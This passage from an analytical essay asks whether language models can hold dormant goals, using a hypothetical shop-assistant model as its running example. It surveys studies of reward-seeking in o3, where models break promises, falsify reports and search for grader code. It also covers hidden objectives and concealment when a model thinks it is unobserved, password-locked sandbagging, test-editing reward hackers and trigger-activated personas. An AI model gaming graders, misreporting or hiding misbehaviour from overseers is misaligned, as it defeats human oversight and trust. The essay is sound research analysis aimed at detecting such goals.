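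Other features affect behaviour in ways that have little to do with what they represent. OpenAI identified the ten features that were best at making misaligned models behave well again. One of them is most active on sad news, such as grief-filled notices. It may work because people who write such notices are usually serious and considerate. It would be strange to call this feature a dormant goal of being good.

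The removal experiment also doesn't show whether the model had a goal or only a concept before fine-tuning. A person must know what lying is to become a liar, but can know this without wanting to lie. If Nadaf removed the model's concept of a reckless speaker, we would expect the model to learn neither reckless medical advice nor general malice, which is what happened.

Suppose researchers found a "salesman" direction in the original Pellow's model. Adding it might make the model push products on people, and removing it throughout training on the 100 conversations might stop the model from learning to promote the shop. Both results would be consistent with the original model understanding what salesmen do but having no goal to sell anything itself.

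A dormant goal would also need something to suppress it, and OpenAI's follow-up comes closest to testing for that. If the assistant feature had been suppressing a malicious goal in the original GPT-4o, turning the feature down should have made the model act on that goal. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour had only a limited ability to cause bad behaviour when turned down. Another AI model described GPT-4o's answers with the assistant feature turned down as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". This counts against a dormant malicious goal in GPT-4o, though the researchers turned down one feature at a time, and several features together might have been suppressing one.

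## Can a motive be revealed by teaching a model only facts?

Steering a model, or training it on examples of a behaviour, may itself produce the behaviour. Light fine-tuning can instead change only what the model believes, without giving it any examples of the behaviour. The experimenter then checks which aim the model's new choices serve.

Suppose everyone in an office learns that the café downstairs gives away a pastry with every coffee before nine, and some people start coming in early. Nobody told them to, and their colleagues had the same information, so the early arrivals probably differ from the others in what they already wanted. Training a model on behaviour can't reveal such a difference, because it is more like paying everyone to come in early.

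The 100 Pellow's conversations contained the aim of promoting the shop, but a document that only describes what would benefit the shop contains no instruction to act on it. If the model starts acting to benefit the shop anyway, the aim probably came from somewhere else, just as the runner who took up stretching already wanted to avoid injury.

### Getting a model to believe something

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. An AI model writes thousands of news articles, memos and textbook pages that treat some claim as true, and the experimenter trains another model to predict their text, as in pre-training. This involves far less training than pre-training does, but still a substantial amount.

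In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training produces anything like belief. They taught Llama 3.3 70B 24 false claims, one at a time, using 40,000 documents for each. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model relied on the claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. It usually did, and most of the claims survived four rounds of argument with another AI model. Claims that contradict basic knowledge held up less well. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

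Putting the claim in the prompt would be much easier, but Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandon beliefs given this way when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that special training strengthens prompted beliefs, but they still don't withstand several turns of push-back. A capable model may also recognise that a convenient claim in its prompt is a test.

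### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

During reinforcement learning, a model that aims to do what its developers intend behaves like one that aims for high scores, as long as the grader (the automated process that scores answers) rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what models believe about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

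Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simple example of the behaviour. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The researchers first taught models about one authority at a time, but this test could not show whom a model was trying to please, because its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that an EU regulation required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model began to write list comprehensions because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the EU.

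Højmark and colleagues therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader wants list comprehensions and that users want ordinary loops. Another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use list comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that served users would have a negative gap. If the documents only made comprehensions more salient, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero.

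The experiment compared six pairs drawn from four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law that should matter little. It used three choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and taught each combination of pair and style in both directions, swapping which authority wanted which option. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four versions of o3, taken from early to late in a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Each copy learned from about 4,600 documents per authority, which described what the authorities wanted, not how AI models behave.

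Across 14 kinds of coding test, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

#### Breaking a promise

Because quotation marks are trivial, Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one test, the model can complete a coding task only with a tool it must promise its supervisor not to use. They taught some copies of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught other copies the reverse.

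| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants the task finished | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by about 2 in the early version. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

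The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it learned from any of the documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty changed much more, and mostly stopped breaking its promises. The late version seems to have kept or broken its promises depending on which it expected the grader to reward.

A single aim, winning the grader's approval, would explain the changes in quotation marks, loops and promises. This is better evidence of a goal than one repeated behaviour, because the model changed its methods when its beliefs changed. A stronger test would have been to block one way of getting a high score and see whether the model looked for another.

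Even if late o3 had this goal, it was not dormant, because it was already guiding behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that, in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 that had learned nothing from the documents looked for the grader's code or otherwise targeted it in up to a third of attempts. Any such goal was hard to notice only because it usually led to the same behaviour as the developers' aims.

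### What comparing stages adds

The gap for a single version of a model is hard to interpret. For example, the documents about the grader might be more vivid or believable than those about users. But all four versions of o3 learned from the same documents, so differences between the documents can't by themselves explain why the gap grew. Something must have changed in the model during reinforcement learning. Comparing the versions also shows roughly when the model changed, which a test of only the finished model could not do.

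If the later versions had simply become better at using what the documents taught them, the gaps between users and leadership should have grown about as much, but they did not. Later versions did mention the taught facts more often in their reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the facts correctly, the gap still grew, but on ten of the 14 tests, at most 1.1% of the earliest version's answers remained.

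The growth was also uneven. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, they estimated only a 17% probability that the grader's advantage over users had increased. All of this evidence comes from one training run, so other runs could turn out differently.

### Models with a known aim

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gaps favoured the authority each copy had learned to please. For example, the copy trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap in the grader's favour when the grader was set against users.

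The result was weaker for the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other kinds of task. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and training shifted the copy towards users without fully reversing this. The method detected the shift, but someone who looked only at which side the copy favoured would have misidentified its trained aim.

A more independent test used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The gap for list comprehensions, averaged over the three authorities opposing the grader, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the cheats these models had learned, so the models seem to have acquired something broader than a habit of editing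 tests.

Samuel Marks and others used a related method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks's team taught models beliefs about what reward models prefer and found that the models then behaved accordingly. A reward model is a network that scores answers during training. The most informative reward-model biases here are those that the model has read about but has never been trained to exploit, because a model that was rewarded for exploiting a bias could be doing so again out of habit. A model that exploits a bias it knows only from documents may be pursuing a general aim of pleasing the reward model, but it may also have learned the behaviour from the documents.

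### When a description teaches the behaviour

Models can learn a behavior from descriptions alone. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training data contained no examples of these chatbots performing their tasks. When asked to answer as one of them, the model performed the right task 17% of the time, up from about 2% before fine-tuning. This worked only when the training data phrased each fact in many different ways. Repeating one sentence 300 times had no clear effect.

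Marks and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2025 study by Hua and others. The experimenters trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. This does not show that the model had always wanted to impress evaluators.

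In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents stating either that Claude often games its scoring system or that it never does. Neither set of documents contained examples of gaming. In the largest model of one series, the rate of gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second.

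We should expect this if the persona selection model is right, because a fact about the assistant is evidence about what sort of character it is. It is also a serious problem for anyone who uses facts to look for a motive, because the test may create the motive it detects, as a fink creates a disposition when someone tests for it.

Descriptions can also make a model readier to learn a behaviour that it does not show at first. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked a small model, in English, for film reviews. They rewarded positive reviews, but gave a reward about ten times larger for any answer in German. A model that had learned about Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time. A control model, whose training data lacked only the facts about Pangolin, never discovered the larger reward. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, likewise found that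 when GPT-4o was trained towards a chatbot's characteristic behaviour, it displayed more of that behaviour if it had previously learned a description of the chatbot. In both cases, an experimenter who didn't know about the earlier documents might have mistaken the result for the return of a dormant goal.

#### Does this undermine the o3 result?

Whether teaching a model only facts can reveal a motive depends on what the facts are about. *Social Priors* (2026) distinguishes beliefs about the world, beliefs about a model's own situation (including its graders) and beliefs about how AI systems behave. The statements about Pangolin, type hints and Claude's gaming all describe how an AI system behaves, so a model can just act as described. The documents for o3 described what its grader and other authorities wanted, so how the model responds depends more on its own aims.

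That is a good reply, but the line between the two kinds of fact is not sharp. One of the documents for o3 reported that solutions with list comprehensions passed 96% of certain quality checks. A model could infer that successful AI models write list comprehensions, and imitate them. It might infer this more readily from facts about the grader than from facts about the leadership, because graders directly shape the models they score. Facts about the grader would then affect its behaviour more, even if it had no aim of getting a high score.

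The early versions of o3 could have made the same inference, so the growth of the gap counts against this explanation. The explanation could still be right, because reinforcement learning might have made o3 more likely to see itself as one of the models that graders shape. The searches for the grader's code are harder to explain this way, since nobody had yet taught the model what successful models do.

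### Controls that would help

Reversing the facts is the most obvious control. It accounts for any effect that both sets of documents share, such as making a topic more prominent, but it can't distinguish an existing aim from a behaviour the model learned from documents describing it. When Hu and colleagues reversed their facts, the behaviour moved in the opposite direction, as it would if the models had just matched what the documents described.

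Facts about another model are more useful for this purpose. If the documents state that a rival company's grader rewards list comprehensions, a model seeking high scores has no reason to use them, since that grader will never score its answers. A model that copies whatever the documents associate with AI systems may start using them anyway. The experiment with Kimi K2.5 came close to this test, because Kimi is not an OpenAI model and the documents were about OpenAI's graders. Kimi's behavior changed much less than gpt-oss-120b's did. But Redwood Research also thought that Kimi had learned cheating less thoroughly, so it isn't clear which difference explains the smaller change.

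In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) studied models that had a known aim but concealed it when they suspected that someone was watching. In one case, the prompt told Kimi K2.6 to care only about increasing a fitness company's membership. A customer then asked whether there was anything to know before paying, and an honest answer would have mentioned the awkward cancellation terms. Given a notice that nobody was checking the conversation, the model withheld the terms only 11% of the time. When it disclosed them, this was usually because it suspected a trap. After fine-tuning on documents that made such notices believable, it withheld the terms 90% of the time. Without the notice, fine-tuning raised the rate from 3% to 14%.

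In that case, the aim came from the prompt. Haroen and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward, which put the aim in its weights. With the notice, fine-tuning this version on the documents raised its misbehaviour from 9% to 33%. The same procedure had no such effect on the original gpt-oss-120b, which they did not expect to have the aim. Fine-tuning the reward-seeking version on unrelated documents also made no significant difference. These controls make it unlikely that the documents created most of the misbehaviour.

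This is closer to releasing a dormant goal than anything in the o3 experiment. A belief that someone was watching kept each model from acting on its aim, and the documents weakened that belief. But the researchers had supplied both the aim and much of the reason for hiding it. They also looked for this kind of concealment in 13 open models that nobody had set up to show it, and found none.

A model may have an aim even if teaching it facts has no effect. It may not have believed the documents, or may not have applied them in the test. Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall taught facts when asked directly but often did not bring them up while working on a task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that teaching a model that gaming its scoring system is compatible with good behaviour did not stop it from becoming broadly misaligned after it learned to game the system. The fine-tuning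 can also damage the aim it is meant to reveal, as Haroen and colleagues found with the reward-seeking version of gpt-oss-120b.

### Facts about a shop

Suppose the company wants to know whether its original chat model, before the 100 conversations, already had the goal of winning business for whichever shop it works for. It could fine-tune one copy on articles and memos in which Pellow's earns much more from people who visit in the morning, although customers get better service in the evening. It could fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two times swapped. None of the documents would mention AI assistants or what they recommend.

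Users would then ask each copy, working as the shop's assistant, when they should visit. The gap is how often the copy that learned mornings are more profitable recommends a morning visit, minus how often the other copy does. A positive gap would suggest that the advice serves the shop, and a negative one that it serves customers. The model might also favour the shop because it assumes its employer wants it to, so both sets of documents should state that Pellow's wants customers to come when it suits them best.

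| Who takes the test | What a positive gap would suggest |
|---|---|
| The original chat model | It may already have had the goal |
| The model after the 100 conversations | Those conversations gave it a goal, or strengthened one, and not just a habit of naming the shop |
| The base model, prompted to act as an assistant | The tendency goes back to pre-training |
| The original model, with facts about a shop it doesn't work for | It follows any shop's interests, or repeats what the documents emphasise |

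The company should also train one copy to serve the shop's interests by many different means, so that it has a model with a known aim. If that copy has a gap of 60 points and the original model has a gap of 2, the test can detect the goal and has found little sign of it in the original. If neither has a clear gap, the company has learned only that its documents did not work.

Even a good test of this kind could miss a dormant goal. If a tendency to give impartial advice was masking the goal, the original model would go on recommending whatever suited the customer, even after learning new facts about the shop's profits.

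The company would need to teach the model a fact that removed whatever was hiding the goal. If the model was impartial only because it expected someone to check its advice, documents stating that nobody checks advice about visiting times might be enough. If it then began to favour the shop's profits, though no document had suggested this, that would be good evidence of a dormant goal, provided that a copy known to lack the goal did not change in the same way. But earlier training could have suppressed the behaviour directly rather than through a belief, and in that case new facts would probably leave it suppressed.

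## If a trained-away goal returns quickly, was it there all along?

Retraining might bring out a suppressed goal even when new facts would not. Suppose Pellow's old supplier trained a model to promote the shop, then trained it to give neutral advice, and later found that retraining it on a few new conversations brought the promotion back. It would be natural to conclude that the goal had never gone away.

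The idea behind this inference comes from research on human memory. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he learned lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and learned them again. The second time took less work. He called the difference savings, which one can express as a share of the original effort:

savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn

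If a person needed 20 readings to memorize a list the first time and 12 the second, the savings are 40%. Some memory of the list must have survived, even if the person could not recite it.

Animals show savings too. According to *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), an animal that has learned to respond to a signal stops responding if the signal keeps coming with nothing after it, but relearns the response quickly when retrained. Sometimes the response returns without retraining, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. Spontaneous recovery is better evidence than fast relearning that the memory survived, because nothing in the meantime could have taught the animal the response again.

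### Faster than what?

Ebbinghaus compared his relearning with his own first attempt. Researchers can make a better comparison with language models by giving copies of one model different histories. One copy learns something and then loses it, another never learns it, and both then get the same training.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, did this with invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the fact. A control copy read about Myrorak and about zoridium equally often, but never together. A third copy learned a wrong answer, queltrium. All three then trained on a stream of other facts, which made the first copy forget much of what it had learned. Zhou then taught each copy the correct answer.

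The first copy still had a small head start, so Zhou compared how much each copy gained. If L(u) is the log-odds of the correct answer over seven alternatives after u steps of relearning, the measure is

[L(u) − L(0)] for the first copy − [L(u) − L(0)] for the control

Averaged over the early steps and 192 facts, the difference was 0.177, so relearning multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 1.19 times as much in the first copy as in the control. The first copy needed about 0.7 fewer steps, which is about 18% of the roughly four steps that a completely new fact takes. The copy that had learned the wrong answer was no faster than the control, so practice at answering questions about Myrorak does not seem to explain the first copy's faster relearning.

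The effect is real but small. The first copy relearned a fact in about three steps, but in the control, the model learned a fact it had never seen almost as quickly. Without the control, an observer might have concluded that the relearned fact had been there all along.

Zhou could not make the first copy forget the fact completely without breaking the model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came closer to removing the difference in behaviour. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the first to copy the second's predictions in both languages until their predictions nearly matched. When they then trained both models on Korean, the one that had once known Korean learned it much faster. They found a similar result for multiplication and division. So two models can behave almost identically while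 one keeps far more of an old ability in its weights.

A slow return is harder to interpret. It doesn't show that nothing survived, because training something away can evidently leave a model slower to learn it than a model that never had it. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had "unlearned" one kind of picture with controls retrained without that kind. After the same amount of retraining, every unlearned model recovered more of the missing kind than the control when the pictures were faces, but less when they were handwritten digits.

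### What survives may be only a part

Even when a control shows clear savings, we still need to work out what the model kept. People who left Korea as young children and grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands often remember no Korean, yet they relearn its sound distinctions unusually fast. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues imitated this with speech-recognition models in *Lost but not erased* (2026). They trained a model on German and then switched it abruptly to French. Within 4,000 steps, its accuracy in German fell to 25.9%, about what it would have scored on scrambled input.

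When a model that had previously learned German was trained on it again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had learned only French. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had started with English, so learning another language first does not explain most of the advantage.

The traces of German were mostly in the first four of the twelve sound-processing layers, before the layers that best distinguish one speech sound from another. Swapping those early layers with the French-only model's reduced the advantage more than swapping later ones. The model mainly retained a sensitivity to low-level features of German sound, so it would be misleading to say that it still knew German.

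The same could happen with a goal. After its neutral training, the Pellow's model might still reliably recognise when a conversation offers a chance to make a sale, but have nothing that steers it towards making one. It would then relearn the goal faster than a control model, even though the goal itself had gone.

### Wrappers and passwords

Sometimes nearly everything survives. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small models on tasks that included counting the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a. A model could therefore get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one:

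answer = g(f(x)), where f(x) is the number of a's in the string x and g(n) = n + 1

Jain and colleagues call the added step g a wrapper. In models that had learned such a shortcut in small training steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a. This is better evidence than fast relearning that the wrapper had masked the ability, in the philosophers' sense, because deleting neurons gives a model no new examples to learn from. The researchers did, however, use the old task to choose the neurons.

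Retraining supported the same conclusion. The models took between about 100 and 3,000 steps to recover the ability to count a's, depending on their earlier training. A control model that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's.

Another of their experiments is closer to a change in disposition. They trained models to write simple stories, some with plot twists, and then trained them not to write twists. The control model's training data contained no stories with twists. Four of the six fine-tuned models still wrote many twists before any retraining, so the useful comparison is between the control and the two models that had fallen to its level.

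| Model | Stories with a twist before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away in larger steps | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away in smaller steps | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists started writing them again before the control learned to, but the control caught up, so a researcher who measured only after 3,000 steps would have found no savings. These percentages are nearly all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from few stories. Still, the control's loss during retraining never fell as low as the other models' loss, which supports the same conclusion.

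*Mechanistically Analyzing* used toy models, but researchers have since hidden abilities in larger ones. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trained capable models to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter one. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

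On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. In the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, one of the experimenters reports that eight examples were enough to do this for a set of difficult mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on demonstrations by a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but didn't fully restore their performance.

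We can interpret these results without a never-trained control, because one demonstration can't teach a model to program, though it could convey a simple aim. The experimenters note that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning brings out something hidden or restores something that was removed.

They also found that fine-tuning on one kind of problem recovered performance on other kinds, including some they had locked with a different password. This finding would be more useful for detecting goals. Suppose Pellow's old supplier had trained the model to promote the shop and to recommend paying by instalments, and later training had removed both habits. If fine-tuning on new conversations that mention only the shop also brought back the advice about instalments, but the same fine-tuning did not produce that advice in a control that had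 never had either habit, the advice must have come from the original weights, and the speed of its return would hardly matter.

### Drifting back towards pre-training

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that post-trained models tend to revert towards the patterns of their pre-training. They saved three versions of a model during one fine-tuning run and trained each on another's answers. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one always produced a lower loss than the reverse, though the difference ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1.

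They also fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews turned negative fastest, then changed more slowly. Training on safe and unsafe replies produced a similar pattern, which was stronger in larger models and models with more pre-training.

Ji and colleagues compare a model to springs joined end to end. When something pulls on the whole chain, a stiff spring stretches less than a weak one. In their theory, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

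(size of dataset) × (change in the model's fit to that dataset) = the same value for every dataset

Under this theory, if pre-training used a million times as much text as post-training, further fine-tuning would disturb what the model learned in post-training a million times more than what it learned in pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single training examples. It describes a restoring force toward the model's pre-trained state that grows as post-training moves the model further from it.

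This may explain why post-training is fragile, but it is weak evidence for dormant goals. The main experiments include no model that lacked the trait, and training on negative reviews teaches negativity as well as undoing positivity. Heavy training on positive reviews could also sharpen a model's distinction between praise and complaint, which would make the training easier to reverse. The pre-training text that supposedly pulls the model back contains every kind of character and opinion. A model could also drift back towards its pre-training without having any goal, just as a stretched spring returns to its old length.

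*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* uses a design closer to Ebbinghaus's. It fine-tuned models on one kind of data, then on the opposite kind, then on the first again. The longer the first stage lasted, the faster the models adapted in the third. Some of the models had emergent misalignment, which training on harmless data appeared to cure. A few steps on bad data then fully restored the broad misalignment.

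The experimenters call this rehearsal priming. Varying the length of the first stage partly serves as a control, because a model with very little early exposure is close to one with none. But a longer first stage may also leave more of the trait in place after the second, so the models might start the third stage with different amounts of it. The result supports the claim that a bad character can leave lasting traces once fine-tuning has put it into a model, but not that the character was there before the first stage.

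The second and third stages also need answers of similar length, because differences in length explained most of the apparent cures in *An Emergent Mirage*. Once the experimenters matched the lengths, their models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Return without retraining

A model's weights don't change while it is idle, so a trained-away behaviour can't return with time alone, as an extinguished behaviour can in an animal. But a new prompt can bring back behaviour that later training seemed to have removed, and unlike retraining, a prompt doesn't change the weights.

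Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterwards, about 0.1% of its answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned. The rate was 0.41% when the prompt asked for each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The remnant is small, at roughly ten answers in 2,400, and appeared mostly on two of the questions.

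Mixing the insecure code with harmless conversations hid much more of the misalignment. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary prompts but 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. Nobody had trained the misalignment away, though. The harmless conversations were part of the mixture, so the model probably learned from the start to misbehave only in certain contexts.

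Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 innocuous personal details, such as a favourite composer, all of which fitted Adolf Hitler. They trained the copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, seven of the ten copies claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of their answers, even when the question used the same answer format as the training examples. When the experimenters told the copies to be funny when role-playing, some claimed to be Hitler as much as 90% of the time and others never did.

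An instruction to be funny does not mention Hitler, so it can't have supplied the identity and meets the requirement that a trigger must not supply the target. The copies that responded to it therefore had something dormant in their weights. Although an identity is not a goal, there is no obvious reason why a trained-in goal could not lie dormant in the same way.

#### A control that went wrong

It is easy to mistake unrelated misaligned answers for remnants of a trained-away goal. A 2026 attempt to reproduce conditional misalignment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. In an early test, 3.3% of this model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% for a control fine-tuned only on the harmless conversations.

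A fuller test showed that the control had acquired a trigger, the model's standard introduction, which identifies it as Qwen. About 5.0% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt included this introduction, compared with 2.1% when it did not. The original model gave no misaligned answers either way. The training software had inserted the introduction into all 10,000 conversations by default, so the model may have learned to associate it with that data. The misalignment may have come from poor advice in some of the supposedly harmless conversations, or the extra training may have undone part of the model's earlier safety training.

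The effect is modest, and it shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.7 when incoherent answers are included. Even so, the model behaved as if a cue had reactivated a bad goal, although nobody had given it one and then trained it away. Without this control, the behavior would have been attributed to the bad medical advice.

### When a fast return is good evidence

A fast return supports dormancy if the model is known to have had the goal and a matched control learns it more slowly. In the Pellow's case, the supplier's history meets the first condition. To test the second, the company could train three copies of the model, one to promote Pellow's, one to promote a rival shop, and one on text about both shops that promotes neither. All three would then get the same training in neutral advice, followed by the same 100 conversations.

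| Which copies take up the goal faster than the one that never promoted a shop? | What probably survived |
|---|---|
| Only the copy that once promoted Pellow's | Something specific to promoting Pellow's |
| Both of the others, about equally | A general aim of promoting shops, or a skill or habit that helps with it |
| Neither | Nothing that speeds up learning, or something that the neutral training still holds back |

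I count the first result as real evidence for dormancy, but not proof. As with the lost German, the model might have kept only part of what it once had. The case for dormancy would be much stronger if the promotion also came back after a prompt that mentioned no shop, or after deleting a few neurons.

This reasoning applies only when the model has been shown to have had the goal before. Otherwise, calling the goal's appearance a return assumes that it was there earlier. When GPT-4o became malicious after training on insecure code, it wasn't returning to an earlier malicious state, so the speed of the change can't count as savings.

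A defender of dormancy might reply that pre-training was the earlier stage, since the base model could write villains before post-training made it a helpful assistant. The right control would then be a model pre-trained on text without villains, just as Jain and colleagues' control was trained on text without twists. If that model became misaligned more slowly, pre-training on villains must have left something behind that helps a model become misaligned, though this could be just the ability to write villains.

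Lee and colleagues' work suggests a partial substitute for knowing the model's history. The company could train a fresh network to copy the original chat model's outputs until the two behaved alike, then fine-tune both on the 100 conversations. If the original took up the goal much faster, its weights would contain something relevant that its ordinary behaviour did not reveal. This might be a goal, or an ability that the new network had no chance to learn from the copied outputs, as with Korean in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

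## Is there always a fact about whether the goal was there?

Suppose the company had a complete record of its original chat model, including every weight and the model's reply to every possible prompt. People could still disagree about whether the model had the goal of winning customers before the 100 conversations, because they might disagree about what it means to have a goal.

The main philosophical theories are easiest to compare in a system that stores its goals in plain English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. A language model does each character's thinking, and a text file holds the character's memories and aims. One character started with the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program gave the language model this aim along with recent memories, and the character invited every resident and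 asked what they would like to do at the party.

On a representational theory, the character wanted the party because it had an inner representation of the party that played the right part in producing its behaviour. On a dispositional theory, wanting the party consisted in being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if the character's beliefs were true. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes interpretationists as holding that a system has a desire if and only if the hypothesis that it has that desire explains its behaviour well. On this view too, the character wanted the party, since little else would connect all those conversations.

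Suppose a character's file includes the line "You want to promote Pellow's", but a bug stops the program from ever reading it. A second character's file has no such line, though a programmer could add one. The two characters behave exactly alike, so an observer can't tell them apart by behaviour alone. On a representational theory, the first might have a dormant goal, while the second lacks the goal but could be given it.

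Even some representational theories might not count the unread line as a goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires must have causal powers, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes that a representation counts as a belief only if the system typically uses it to produce output. The unread line does nothing, so it could count as a goal only because of what it would do if the program read it. Chalmers (2025) allows for this in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where he describes dispositional attitudes as typically inactive but capable of being activated. He says that a neural network would hold them in its weights. This leaves open whether fine-tuning activates an attitude or creates one.

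### What would a dormant structure represent?

A researcher can't read a chat model's goals from a file, and would have to work out what a structure in its weights represents. Chalmers warns that finding the right concepts isn't enough to identify a goal. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and it could be treating either as a goal, a belief or a supposition. A structure that combines Pellow's with higher sales might be a belief that the shop is doing well rather than a goal of raising its sales.

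Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers use to decide what a state represents. One is based on the information the state carries, so a state represents cats if it is reliably active when cats are around. The other is based on the state's use, meaning the behaviour and further processing it drives. Information does little to separate goals from beliefs, because a shopkeeper and a tax inspector may both keep track of sales, though only the shopkeeper wants to increase them. Use separates goals from beliefs much better, but a dormant structure has no current use.

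On some theories, what a structure inside a model is directed at depends on the conditions in which the model learned. A structure that Pellow's old supplier had trained to increase sales could then still be directed at sales after later training disconnected it. If a structure had never done anything, it would be hard to say why it was directed at sales rather than at nothing. On these theories, calling a goal dormant is partly a claim about the model's history.

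### Where the theories agree and disagree

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares believing something to having a personality trait. Being hot-tempered just means matching, closely enough, a cluster of dispositions such as getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly. Some people match only part of the cluster, and there doesn't have to be a hidden fact about whether they are really hot-tempered.

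Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences in the cluster of dispositions for a belief. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he suggests that we could still say a model without such experiences has a "belief*", with an asterisk, if it has the other dispositions. The working definition of a goal does not require consciousness either, so his account of partial matches can apply to goals too.

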